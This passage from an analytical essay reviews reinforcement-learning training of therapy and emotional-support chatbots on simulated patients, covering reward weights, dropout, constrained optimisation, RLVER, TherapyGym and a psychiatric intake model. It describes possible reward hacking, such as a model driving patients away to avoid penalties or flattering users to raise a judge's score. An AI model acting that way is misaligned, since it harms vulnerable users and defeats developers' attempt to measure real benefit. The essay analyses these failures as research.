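The difference between three suicides and one is not statistically significant, so it is not evidence that ChatGPT MI prevents suicide. If one of ChatGPT Basic's three patients had survived, with all else equal, the break-even weight of a death would have risen from 73 to 146 weeks of increased shame. The example shows only that the choice of weights decides which model counts as better. Many people would say that a death is worse than 73 weeks of increased shame, and probably worse than 146, but the audit can't determine the right weight. A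 serious reward function would also need separate weights for a relapse, a neglected duty at work and a suicide attempt.

Even a carefully chosen weight may not have the intended effect. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly and keep its answers under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Keeping answers short was the easier goal, and the model learned it first. Cutting the weight on length to three-quarters or a half had little effect on the share of answers that were too long. On the hardest problems, that share clearly rose only when they cut the weight to a quarter.

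Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. With this change and separate normalisation, accuracy on a difficult competition test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Making a simulated patient sound hopeful might similarly be easier for a therapist model than preventing a relapse. The trainer could reward a fall in hopelessness only if the patient was not drinking more by the end. This would stop the model from earning only the easier reward, but it would also give no credit for helping a patient through a relapse.

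### Feeling worse for a while

Patients may need to feel worse for a while before they get better, which Steenstra and colleagues call a "therapeutic paradox". They cite estimates of adverse events in human therapy that range from 3% to over 50%, depending on how researchers defined and measured them. The literature they draw on separates side effects of correct treatment from harm caused by mistakes, but an outcome reward does not distinguish between the two.

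Suppose two therapist models treat the same simulated patient, whose hopelessness starts at 3. One reassures the patient, and the hopelessness scores after the four sessions are 2, 3, 3 and 3. The other asks about the patient's drinking and the harm it has done, and the scores are 4, 4, 3 and 2. If the reward is the drop in hopelessness after the first session, the reassuring model gets +1 and the other gets −1. If it is the drop over the whole course, they get 0 and +1.

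Because the per-turn changes cancel, a rise in hopelessness doesn't lower the total reward if the patient later recovers. The formula never removes its penalties for the other harms, so a week of increased shame after an honest conversation still lowers the reward by c, even if the patient is much better a month later. The formula could instead score some of these harms by whether they persist at the end. That would be reasonable for shame or a strained relationship but not for a suicide attempt.

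A longer horizon is the obvious way to keep temporary distress from counting against the therapist model, but each rollout then takes more compute, and credit for the outcome has to be divided among more messages. Four sessions may still be too few, since real therapy can go wrong in its middle or final stages. For much longer simulations, Steenstra and colleagues warn of "persona drift", in which the patient model gradually loses its character and becomes as agreeable as the underlying language model. If an aggressive patient mellows by session 20, the therapist model may appear to have succeeded when the patient model has only drifted out of character.

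Timing matters to real clinicians too. The clinician who recalled that early clients liked them but did poorly said they eventually learned to be supportive for two sessions before becoming more confronting. A reward computed after the first session could teach a model to be supportive, but it would not reward becoming more confronting later.

### Patients who leave

Counting crises during sessions leaves out any that patients have after they quit therapy. Judged on this measure alone, the deliberately harmful agent in the audit, which was instructed to shame its patients, looks like the safest therapist. It had significantly fewer crises involving self-harm than the other conditions did. The regression results imply that, in the first session, Character.AI had about 12 times as many as the harmful agent, and ChatGPT Basic about 23 times as many.

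Steenstra and colleagues think that the harmful agent's patients probably left before they could express that much distress. Since the comparison covers only the first session, they would have had to end that session early, which the simulator allows. Or the patients may not have confided in an agent that was insulting them. In either case, the low count does not show that the patients were safe.

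Dropout also complicates the comparison between ChatGPT Basic's 217 adverse outcomes and ChatGPT MI's 362. The first-session results imply that about 17 of ChatGPT Basic's 30 patients quit in the week after that session, compared with about 8 of ChatGPT MI's. That left at most 13 patients who could have later harms counted under ChatGPT Basic, and at most 22 under ChatGPT MI. Dropout over the whole course did not differ significantly between the conditions, but ChatGPT Basic's total may be lower at least partly because it had fewer patients left.

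The same thing could distort training. The audit found an average of about 4.7 adverse outcomes per session, leaving out the harmful agent. At that rate, a patient who stays for all four sessions would have about 19, while one who quits after the first would have about 5, including the dropout itself. If c applies equally to every harm, the therapist model avoids about 14 penalties when a patient quits after the first session. Losing patients can therefore increase its reward, unless those who stay become much less hopeless. A model could learn to drive patients away without anything like a plan to do so.

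Counting dropout as an adverse outcome, as the audit does, is not enough. At these rates, the penalty would need to grow by the equivalent of about 14 ordinary harms before early dropout stopped increasing the model's reward. A penalty that large would push the model to keep people talking, which is also the problem with rewarding engagement. Dropout is also not always a bad sign. Steenstra and colleagues point out that people with milder alcohol problems often attend only one or two sessions of motivational interviewing, however good the care is.

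A better approach would be to keep simulating patients who quit and count their drinking and hopelessness until the end of the fourth week, just as a clinical trial can follow up participants who stop treatment. Dropout itself would then carry no penalty, but the therapist model's reward would still depend on how the patient did afterward. The audit's simulator stops when a patient drops out, so it would need a small extension. The language model would also have to predict reasonably well how people do after they leave therapy, and nobody has checked that it can.

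### Limits instead of weights

The trainer could also set a limit on serious harm. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adapts GRPO so that developers can limit how often a behaviour occurs without having to tune reward weights by hand. With this method, training would maximise the average fall in hopelessness while keeping the rate of simulated suicide at or below some limit ε.

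The algorithm enforces the limit with a penalty weight, λ, which changes during training:

new λ = max(0, old λ + k × (observed rate − ε))

Here k sets the size of each adjustment. λ rises while the rate of simulated suicides is above the limit, which increases the penalty for each one, and falls once the rate is below the limit. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a similar method to train models that control robots, because the results of a fixed penalty depend heavily on its weight.

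With a limit on the simulated suicide rate, designers have to decide how often a simulated suicide is acceptable, rather than how many weeks of shame equal a death. That decision is also uncomfortable, but it is closer to the ones clinicians and regulators already make about risky treatments. If the algorithm succeeds in enforcing the limit, training can't push the suicide rate above it in exchange for a slightly better hopelessness score.

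The limit works only if the measured rate is accurate. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse harmful requests, with separate limits on harmful answers and refusals. One automatic scorer overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so the penalty for refusing kept rising even though the model was wrongly refusing only about 2% of the time. The share of harmful answers was 7.6%, only slightly lower than the 8.9% under standard GRPO.

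A simulator in which nearly 9% of patients die within a month could cause the same failure. If the trainer set the limit at a realistic rate, and the language model kept writing suicides into the story whatever the therapist did, λ would keep rising until the suicide term outweighed the rest of the reward. Setting the limit relative to a baseline, such as the rate among the same simulated patients when they only read the booklet, would make more sense. Measuring either rate would take far more than the audit's 30 courses per condition. To be 95% confident that a rate is below 1 in 1,000, a trainer would need about 3,000 rollouts with no simulated suicides.

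A limit on the average can also hide harm to a particular group. The "chronic severe" drinkers made up only a tenth of the audit's courses of treatment, so a model could do badly with them and still keep its overall rate low. Separate limits for each type of patient would prevent this, but each limit would need a few thousand rollouts of its own.

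## Models trained on how simulated users feel

The existing systems closest to Steenstra and colleagues' proposal are emotional-support chatbots trained on a simulated user's mood. Most of these simulated users are upset about work, school or a relationship, and each conversation lasts about ten exchanges. But the training loop is much like the proposed one, and its reward is a language model's estimate of how the simulated user now feels.

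### RLVER's simulated user

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the most direct example, built at Tencent. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with no special training in emotional support, on 500 invented scenarios. The simulated users come from SAGE, a benchmark that some of them had built to rank chatbots. Each user has a personality, a detailed account of what has gone wrong, and a hidden wish. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, simulates the users.

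After every reply from the policy, DeepSeek-V3 writes down what the reply was trying to convey, whether it fits the user's purpose and hidden wish, what the user is thinking, and how the reply makes the user feel. It then raises or lowers the user's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points. It writes the user's answer from a second prompt that includes the analysis and the new score. A user whose score reaches 100 says thank you and goodbye, and one whose score drops to 0 leaves the conversation. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

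The policy receives the lowest possible reward when a simulated user walks out, which avoids the problem from the previous section, where losing a patient could increase the reward. It also gets no extra reward for keeping a fully contented user talking.

In the prompt, a high score means that the user "enjoys and is engaged in the current dialogue". The score therefore measures how much the user likes the conversation, and Wang and colleagues call it a proxy for satisfaction. It is closer to the alliance questionnaire in Steenstra and colleagues' audit, on which the Character.AI persona did so well, than to the hopelessness score.

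Of the 500 training users, 66 have a hidden wish for the other person to agree that they did nothing wrong, and 57 have a hidden wish for sincere praise for what they did. With these users, a model gets the most reward by agreeing or praising, whatever the facts. But another 66 want a critical analysis of the underlying problems and 66 want help to reflect on themselves, so a model that flatters everyone will do badly with some of them. Wang and colleagues rely on this variety to limit reward hacking, and it probably does limit the crudest kind. In all eight groups, though, the policy does well by working out what the user wants and supplying it, while a therapist sometimes has to do something other than what the patient wants.

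### In what sense the score is "verifiable"

In mathematics, a reward is verifiable because a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. Wang and colleagues call their reward verifiable on the grounds that each change in emotion follows "deterministically" from the user's personality, history, situation and goals. But DeepSeek-V3 writes the reasoning steps and estimates the final score, and there is no correct score to compare its estimate with. If the same transcript always produced the same score, the score would be repeatable but not necessarily accurate.

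DeepSeek-V3 gives reasons for every change in a user's score, so a reader can see why a score fell by 4 and disagree. This is an advantage over a reward model that produces only a number. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the score correlated strongly with the Barrett–Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of a helping relationship. The correlation is evidence that the score reflects rapport, but it doesn't show whether patients would recover.

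### Scores before and after training

Wang and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm. They tried each with and without a "thinking" step, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it replies. The table gives the average final emotion score on 100 new scenarios. Before training, the model scored 13.3.

| Algorithm | Without thinking | With thinking |
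|---|---|---|
| PPO | 61.7 | 79.2 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 72.0 |

With the best combination, the share of conversations ending with a fully satisfied user rose from 2% to 42%, and the share ending with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model lost little general ability. Its score on a mathematics test fell from 77.8 to 76.6.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, scored 82.4 on the same scenarios. But the Qwen model was trained and tested on the same kind of simulated user, with DeepSeek-V3 as the simulator both times. In casual conversation, which the training didn't cover, the Qwen model scored 62.1 and Gemini scored 83.3.

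The ranking of the two algorithms is also unsettled. When Wang and colleagues tracked scores on 30 of the test scenarios during training, GRPO with thinking reached 83.8 and PPO with thinking reached 79.7, the reverse of the final ranking.

According to DeepSeek-V3's labels, training also led the models to use more praise and more of what Wang and colleagues call deep empathy, while advice stayed rare. Without the thinking step, the models tended towards stock reassurance such as "I'm here for you". Wang and colleagues see the overall change as a move towards genuine empathy, but the models could also have learned to write whatever DeepSeek-V3 scores highly. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, though the better scores are unlikely to have come simply from longer replies. Only language models scored the conversations, and no real users took part.

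### A user who is easy to please

Wang and colleagues also built a more reserved user, who never reveals the hidden wish and responds well only to replies that address it. The standard user may cheer up at general encouragement. When both users received the same replies, the standard user's score rose after 52.4% of them and the reserved user's after 33.1%. Wang and colleagues then used PPO to train models on each user and tested every model on both.

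| Trained on | Thinking step | Tested on standard user | Tested on reserved user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard user | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Reserved user | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Standard user | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Reserved user | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training on the reserved user produced worse models, even when they were tested on that user. According to Wang and colleagues, this is probably because a weak model seldom pleases such a user and so gets little feedback to learn from.

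This is a problem for the proposal because a patient who is thinking about suicide may well be guarded, and a realistic simulator would have to reproduce that. A developer who picks the simulator that gives the best training results will tend to pick one that is too easily pleased. Training could perhaps begin with easy patients and move on to guarded ones. The best model also lost about 20 points when the simulated user became more reserved, even though DeepSeek-V3 still simulated the user. Moving from simulated users to real ones would be a much larger change.

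### Learning from rewritten conversations

The earlier *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) bases its reward on real people's ratings. It starts from 1,053 conversations between a person with a problem and a human supporter. The person seeking help rated the strength of their negative emotion from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation, and the reward is the fall between the two ratings.

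Most of these conversations were far from ideal, so Hong and colleagues had a language model improve them. The method relies on the fact that a mistake is easier to spot once you have seen how the other person reacted:

1. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, reads a finished conversation and suggests three places where the supporter could have said something better.
2. A version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on the real conversations takes one of the new replies and writes the rest of the conversation from there.
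3. GPT-3.5 estimates the person's final emotion, with ten real conversations and their ratings as examples.

In one case, a student under pressure from their parents starts at 4. GPT-3.5 rates the end of the rewritten conversation 2, so the reward is 2.

Hong and colleagues used fine-tuning in the second step because they found that many language models without it wrote overly agreeable people, which made the rewritten conversations turn out too well. They also trained a separate model on the least successful quarter of the real conversations, to imitate people who are harder to help.

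Hong and colleagues expanded the data to five times its original size and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They trained the model offline, meaning it learned from this fixed dataset without holding new conversations.

In the test, 15 people talked to each of five chatbots three times. They rated the conversations themselves, so the simulator that supplied the training rewards was not used for scoring.

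| Chatbot | Fall in negative emotion | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on real and rewritten conversations | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Imitation of the best rewritten conversations | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| GPT-3.5 with a prompt | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Imitation of the best human conversations | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on conversations GPT-3.5 invented | 1.1 | 2.7 |

The last row is the most relevant to the proposal. That chatbot was trained with the same algorithm, but on conversations with no real person on either side, and it reduced negative emotion no more than simple imitation did. The study is small and GPT-3.5 is a weak model by current standards, so a better simulator might produce better results. Still, the study compared the methods directly by testing them on real users, and training on wholly synthetic data worked less well.

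Each participant picked a problem from the original collection, such as depression or a job crisis, and talked about it in every conversation. Some may have been acting, and the ratings may not mean much by the fifteenth conversation about the same problem. It is also uncertain whether reinforcement learning worked better than imitating the rewritten conversations. A rough calculation that treats the 45 conversations per chatbot as independent suggests a difference of 0.3 could be due to chance.

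### Rewarding a reply for what happens next

RLVER rewards a conversation as a whole. Other projects simulate the next few turns and reward each reply for its effect on those turns. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* built a comparison model this way.

In that 2025 work, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the simulated person felt worse, the same or better, or had solved the problem. It did this ten times per turn, and the average became the score. Of two candidate replies, the one whose simulated continuation scored higher became the preferred example for training.

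*Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and Wang, 2025) simulates the conversation until a language model acting as critic rates the user's problem as resolved, or until time runs out. A reply's score is the average of the critic's rating and 1 divided by the number of turns. If the critic gives full marks, a problem solved in two turns scores 0.75 and one solved in ten scores 0.55. A second model learns to predict which replies will score above a threshold, and its predictions serve as the reward in GRPO. Rewarding speed seems questionable to me as a clinical goal, since some problems, such as grief, have no quick solution.

 

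*MICA* (2026) tracks how far a simulated user is from having their needs for empathy met, and rewards each reply for reducing that distance. A reward based on the distance itself would give a poor reply too much credit whenever the user was already doing well. The design draws on the potential-based shaping described in the previous section.

*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator, MindFlow, that keeps separate scores for how the user feels and how well the user understands the problem and what to do about it. It weights each score according to the user's current level of arousal, because someone who is very agitated can't make much use of advice.

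In one example, a user can't get through to a withdrawn friend. The emotion and understanding scores both start at 40, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Two turns later, emotion is at 48 and understanding is at 43, so the formula gives the first reply 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7. Looking two turns ahead worked better than looking one or three turns ahead.

If one score rises and the other falls, the weights become equal. Bo and colleagues intend this to stop a gain on one side from making up for harm on the other, but it only partly does so, because a gain of 4 and a loss of 2 still earn a reward of 1.

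The trained model, NeMo, averaged 79.1 on MindFlow, compared with 58.9 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B and 66.9 for a model trained by RLVER's method. Most of NeMo's improvement came before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2, given the simulated user's hidden needs, first rewrote the model's replies, and the model learned to imitate the suitable rewrites. This raised its score to 73.5, and reinforcement learning added another 5.6 points. Reinforcement learning added only 1.7 points when the simulated users' arousal worked differently from that of the users in training.

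MindFlow supplied both the rewards and these test scores, but Bo and colleagues also tested the models on other simulators, which gives a partial check on RLVER's method. When MindFlow ran on an OpenAI model instead of DeepSeek-V3.2, the RLVER model's lead over the untrained model shrank from 8.0 points to 2.1. Its lead was 0.7 points on the simulator from the value reinforcement project, though that score measured the user's thinking and RLVER trains on emotion. NeMo led the untrained model by 10.3 points on the same simulator, so its training seems to carry over better.

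NeMo's result with the OpenAI model is harder to trust because its three scores match, to two decimal places, those Bo and colleagues list elsewhere for GPT-4o on the original simulator. This looks like a copying error in one of the two places.

Four college students compared transcripts of NeMo and the RLVER model talking with simulated users, and preferred NeMo's on most criteria. No real user talked to either model. Several large general-purpose models scored slightly higher than NeMo on MindFlow without this training, so the method may mainly help small models catch up.

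### The distance from hopelessness and suicide

*When Clients Stop Following* (2026) comes a little closer to therapy. It trains a counselling model with a reward based on RLVER's. The reward increases when the simulated client's emotion score rises and when the conversation moves through the stages of counselling. Moving to the next stage earns more when the emotion score is high, and departing from the process brings a penalty.

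But Steenstra and colleagues have a different outcome in mind from a better mood at the end of a conversation, and their simulation continues into the following weeks. RLVER's simulation ends with the conversation. A policy that assures a user that a family quarrel was entirely the other side's fault is therefore rewarded even if this advice would make the quarrel worse later. None of the eight hidden wishes involves suicidal thoughts either, so high scores on this benchmark are not evidence that a model can handle them.

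A limited literature search in December 2026 found no published system trained on a simulated patient's symptom score or on simulated suicide. The closest clinical example was Schmidgall and colleagues' psychiatric intake model, which has no outcome reward.

A simple first experiment would be to run an RLVER-trained model and the same model before that training through Steenstra and colleagues' four-week simulation. If the trained model's simulated patients felt better during sessions but were just as hopeless after four weeks, mood within a conversation would be a poor training target, even by the simulator's measures.

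## Models trained in simulation on how well the clinician performs

A trainer can also use a simulated patient but reward the model for how well it performs as a clinician, rather than for how the patient feels at the end. Projects that used these process rewards have produced the best clinical evidence so far for training in simulation, including a blinded trial with psychiatrists. They measured how well a model conducts an interview or a therapy session, but none measured whether patients got better.

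### Google DeepMind's psychiatric intake model

Schmidgall and colleagues trained a model to carry out a first psychiatric interview by text. The model has to find out what is wrong, rank possible diagnoses, propose a plan and decide how urgent the case is. They started from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and followed the method of ResidencyRL, which Liévin and colleagues had used for general medical consultations. There, clinicians compared the trained model with its untrained version in 97 cases, without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained one in 87.6% of them.

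An automated pipeline generated the psychiatric patients. It drew a diagnosis from 15 areas of psychiatry, with common conditions drawn more often, and then an age, sex, personality and level of effort, which set how much the patient wrote. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, expanded these into a full case with a history, a correct diagnosis, recommended treatments and rules about what the patient would reveal and when. The last stage added complications, such as a physical illness that looks like a psychiatric one, and discarded cases that contradicted themselves or gave the answer away. Of 50,000 requested cases, 48,243 passed. Clinicians did not review the cases individually, so the diagnoses treated as correct came from a language model.

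Psychiatrists did review a separate set of 127 test cases, and one shows how the disclosure rules work. Connor Bradley is a 27-year-old software developer whose employer wants psychiatric clearance after he sent "visionary emails" to the executives. He is hostile and sleeps an hour or two a night. Two weeks earlier he started high-dose steroids for his asthma, and they have made him manic. He says when he started them only if the interviewer first acknowledges his frustration and explains the medical reason for asking. An interviewer who skips that step will probably diagnose bipolar disorder and may recommend lithium, which is risky with his blood pressure medication.

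Another Gemini model plays the patient and keeps track of two hidden states, mood and reliability. Mood can be, for example, anxious, frustrated or optimistic. Reliability can be truthful, withholding, downplaying, exaggerating, forgetful or talkative. Both start at random. After each message from the clinician, the model is called twice, first to judge how well the clinician handled the situation and update the two states, and then to write the patient's reply. A patient who doesn't feel heard can therefore deny something they would otherwise have admitted when asked the same question.

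The reward has no term for either state. If the model annoys the patient, it loses points mainly because the patient then holds back facts the model needed, or because the transcript reads badly. This is the main difference from the systems in the previous section, which used the simulated user's mood as the reward.

### A reward with large safety penalties

At the end of each simulated interview, Gemini 3.1 Pro acts as the judge model. It reads the transcript along with the diagnoses and plan that the policy submitted, and the reward is

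R = 3C − F₁ − F₂ − E

with the result kept between −6 and 3.

- C is the clinical score, from 0 to 1. Diagnosis and management make up a little over half of it, and communication, psychiatric assessment and documentation make up the rest.
- F₁ is the largest penalty that applies from a list of general failures.
- F₂ is the largest penalty that applies from a list of failures typical of difficult or deceptive patients.
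- E covers practical errors, such as failing to end the consultation. It also includes a charge for length, which begins at 30 messages from the clinician and reaches a full point at 40.

| List | Failure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| F₁ | Recommending a treatment that is unsafe for this patient | 3.0 |
| F₁ | Making things up | 2.0 |
| F₁ | Giving out the treatment plan before the history is complete | 2.0 |
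| F₁ | Settling on a diagnosis too early | 2.0 |
| F₂ | Missing a warning sign of acute danger | 2.0 |
| F₂ | Going along with an inappropriate request | 2.0 |
| F₂ | Missing a critical question | 1.5 |
| F₂ | Rating the case as less urgent than it is (under-triage) | 1.5 |

The safety penalties are large enough that a skilful interview can't make up for them. If the policy interviews well, with a clinical score of 0.8, but sends home a patient who needed emergency care, the reward is 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9. A mediocre interview with a score of 0.4 and no safety failure gets 1.2, and a flawless interview that ends with a dangerous prescription gets zero.

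Taking only the largest penalty from each list avoids penalizing one mistake several times. But it also means that once the policy has missed a warning sign and lost 2 points, under-triage adds no further penalty. The clinical score includes an item for urgency, so the policy still has some incentive to judge urgency correctly, but a much weaker one.

Psychiatric cases made up 48% of the training mix. Another 35% were general medical cases, which Schmidgall and colleagues included so the model would still recognise, for example, an overactive thyroid that looks like anxiety. Most of the rest were for practising history-taking. Only 2% were adversarial cases, in which the patient conceals a crisis or tries to manipulate the clinician.

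### The trial with psychiatrists

Schmidgall and colleagues then tested the model on 60 of the 127 reviewed cases, with 32 psychiatrists playing the patients. For each case, one psychiatrist played the patient twice, once with the trained model and once with the untrained one, at least 48 hours apart and without knowing which was which. Both models had the same detailed instructions and tools, so the difference comes from the training. Fifteen other psychiatrists, also blinded, scored the transcripts. The trained model got the higher total score in 46 of the 60 pairs (76.7%).

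| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical skills, scored from transcripts (1 to 5) | 2.32 | 3.04 |
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Good communication practices, as noted by the "patient" | 65.2% | 82.0% |

Training raised the model's score on the clinical skills scale from below 3, which means satisfactory, to just above it. The largest gains were in asking about past illnesses and physical symptoms. The psychiatrists playing patients also rated the trained model as more empathic (3.39 against 2.89). But fostering a relationship with the patient was the only one of the 18 clinical skills that did not improve significantly. The Working Alliance Inventory, the longer relationship questionnaire from Steenstra and colleagues' audit, showed no difference either. Only 21 pairs had usable answers,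 though, because many of its questions make little sense after a single interview.

The untrained model was a weak baseline. It ended its interviews after a median of 8 messages, too few for a full psychiatric history, while the trained model sent a median of 60. Some of what the trained model learned may simply be to keep asking questions. Length does not seem to explain all of the improvement, since the cases with the biggest difference in length did not have significantly bigger gains in score. The trial did not compare the trained model with a human clinician or a larger model, so it shows that the training helped this small model but not how good the result is by ordinary standards.

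### Changing the rater and the patient

The trial also allowed a rare check on the simulation. Schmidgall and colleagues scored the same 60 cases in three ways: with psychiatrists playing the patients and rating the transcripts, with the judge model rating the transcripts instead, and with the judge model rating the transcripts and the simulator playing the patients.

The benefit of training is reported as a standardised gain, which is the average difference in performance between the trained and untrained models divided by how much that difference varies from case to case. If the differences followed a bell curve, a standardised gain of 0.71 would mean that the trained model did better in about 76% of cases, and a gain of 2.11 would mean about 98%.

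| Who played the patient | Who scored the transcript | Standardised gain |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | Psychiatrists | 0.71 |
| Psychiatrists | Judge model | 1.48 |
| Simulator | Judge model | 2.11 |

The training looked about three times as effective in full simulation as it did to psychiatrists. Some of the difference between the first two rows is probably noise in the human scores. Only one psychiatrist rated each transcript, and different psychiatrists rated the two transcripts in a pair, which makes the differences between paired scores more variable and so lowers the standardised gain. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the second and third rows, because the same judge model scored both. On the judge's 0-to-1 scale, the average gain rose from 0.21 with human patients to 0.34 with simulated ones.

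The judge model also favored the trained model too often. It chose the trained model's transcript in 55 of the 60 pairs, including all 14 in which the psychiatrists did not prefer it. So if training had made the model worse at some kinds of case, this judge would not have identified them.

Gains in simulation barely predicted which cases improved with people. Case by case, the gains in full simulation and the gains that psychiatrists saw had a correlation of 0.09. The correlation was 0.40 when the judge model and the psychiatrists scored the same transcripts, but 0.14 when the judge stayed the same and only the patient changed, so the simulated patient seems to be the main reason for the mismatch. Developers therefore can't use the simulator to find the cases where the model needs more practice.

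The trained model's interviews were also longer with the psychiatrists, with a median of 60 messages compared with 16 with simulated patients. The untrained model's median was 8 with both. Training deducted a full point of reward for any interview over 40 messages, yet at least half of the trained model's interviews with psychiatrists exceeded that limit. The simulated patients may have revealed more in each answer, but the psychiatrists also used a different chat interface, and Schmidgall and colleagues did not separate the two effects. Distressed patients might give up during interviews this long, even though psychiatrists playing patients had a reason to continue.

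Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that simulated tests can rank models and expose weaknesses, but can't measure how large a difference is or identify the cases where one model does better. They still think the simulator was good enough to train in, because the model's improvement held up when humans played the patients and scored the results. That seems fair, though the result comes from one model and one task. It is direct evidence that a model can learn something useful from a simulator that is wrong in many details.

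For their main safety result, Schmidgall and colleagues tested both models on 256 adversarial cases, in which simulated patients hid a crisis behind a harmless complaint, invented symptoms or pressed for unsuitable drugs. Training cut under-triage from 30.5% to 12.9%, missed warning signs from 10.9% to 6.2%, and unsafe treatment recommendations from 6.2% to 0.8%. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because a simulator played the patients and a judge model did the scoring, the same combination that exaggerated the gains in the other test.

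Even if the 12.9% figure is accurate, the trained model failed to escalate 33 of the 256 cases. In most of those 33 cases, the patient was actively concealing a crisis. A filter on the model's output can block a dangerous prescription but can't add a question that the model never asked, so Schmidgall and colleagues want safeguards outside the model.

### TherapyGym

*TherapyGym* applies a process reward to therapy, which, unlike an intake interview, aims to change the patient over more than one conversation. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in CBT sessions of ten messages, five from each side, with simulated patients based on the Patient-Psi profiles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the judge model. The main training run produced 17,920 sessions and cost roughly $700, most of it for the judge.

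The reward is based on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to assess CBT therapists. It rates 11 skills from 0 to 6, including setting an agenda, asking for feedback and assigning homework. Huang and colleagues added four safety failures: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse, or serious trouble with daily life. The reward for a session is

R = (sum of nine skill ratings, each divided by 6) − 0.1 × (number of safety failures)

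The reward leaves out two of the 11 skills, both central to CBT, because the experts agreed too little when rating them. One is guided discovery, in which the therapist helps patients reach their own conclusions, and the other is the application of CBT techniques.

The safety penalty is very small. All four safety failures together subtract 0.4 points, while the skills are worth up to 9. Raising a single skill by one point on the 0-to-6 scale adds about 0.17, so a slightly better agenda more than offsets the penalty for ignoring a suicidal patient. In the DeepMind reward, by contrast, missing a warning sign subtracts two-thirds of the highest possible score.

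Huang and colleagues say they also tried penalties of 0.2 and 1.0, but these often made the reward negative early on and destabilised training. A negative reward should not be a problem in itself, since GRPO only compares each rollout with the others in its group. More likely, a large penalty outweighed the differences in skill, as the penalty for a simulated suicide did in the earlier example. The judge model's false alarms are another reason for caution about a large penalty, because much of the training signal would have come from mistakes. When Huang and colleagues checked the judge against experts, it flagged 52 sessions for failing to address a risk of harm, and the experts agreed with only 21 of those flags. It missed 5 sessions that the experts had flagged.

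The penalty was small, but with it the average rate of safety failures, as scored by the judge model, fell from 0.38 to 0.13. Without it, the rate rose to 0.43, so learning CBT technique did not by itself make the model safer. The penalty probably worked because a single failure can still lower one rollout's score below that of another that is about equally skilful.

Two CBT practitioners rated 20 sessions from each version of the model without knowing which was which. The average skill score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and the rate of safety failures fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The practitioners were co-authors of the study, but an outside clinician who rated ten sessions from each version also found a large improvement, from 0.19 to 0.69. The practitioners judged that the model failed to address a crisis in half of the sessions before training and in a fifth afterwards,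 which is still far too many.

### Other patients, other judges

Huang and colleagues next tested the model on two patient simulators not used in its training. One was SimPatient, the earlier system for training counsellors. Each version of the model held 20 sessions with each simulator, and the scores below cover all 11 skills.

| Simulator | Skill before | Skill after | Safety failures before | Safety failures after |
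|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent MI | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| SimPatient | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The gains are about as large as with the original patients. The two skills not included in the reward also improved, with guided discovery, for instance, rising from 0.04 to 0.73 with SimPatient. The model evidently learned more than how to handle one simulator. The RLVER model, by contrast, lost most of its advantage when another language model played the user.

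The same judge model scored all these sessions, so Huang and colleagues also had two other language models rescore a set of earlier conversations. The trained model scored well ahead with both. The researchers also tried to raise the original judge's scores artificially by inserting CBT jargon into a therapist's messages or making the messages longer, but neither change raised the score.

It is less clear what a high score means. Huang and colleagues ran the judge on 133 sessions led by human clinicians, and it separated the good sessions from the bad ones well, with averages of 0.41 and 0.13. The trained model, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scores about 0.6, but this doesn't show that it is a better therapist than the clinicians in the good sessions. The comparison is rough, since a counsellor who isn't practising CBT has no reason to assign CBT homework, but it suggests that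 the score rewards displaying every technique. Teaching the model to imitate real CBT therapists from session transcripts even lowered its score from 0.20 to 0.14.

Rewriting the model's instructions, without any training, produced about two-thirds of the gain seen with reinforcement learning. The original instructions contained little more than directions to be a CBT therapist and to be "colloquial and concise". Huang and colleagues had a program rewrite them using the judge's feedback, which made the judge's criteria clearer to the model. The score on all 11 skills rose from 0.20 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 after reinforcement learning.

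### Rewards from a tournament

Judge models that grade one conversation at a time tend to give every conversation similar marks. Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHEPASS*, have the judge compare two models instead. Twelve language models each counsel the same 100 simulated clients, most of them teenagers, and the judge picks the better of two models on each of 12 dimensions, such as empathy, memory and handling a crisis. The clients follow a script that tests particular skills at particular moments. For example, a client might test the model's memory by asking, "Remember that conflict with my brother?"

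Chen and colleagues used the results of these contests to train a separate reward model to score the winning reply higher, then used its scores to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO. Unlike the other two projects, this one rewards single replies, so the reward doesn't reflect how the conversation eventually turns out. On 100 new clients, the trained model won 59.5% of its contests with the original, lost 26.0% and tied the rest.

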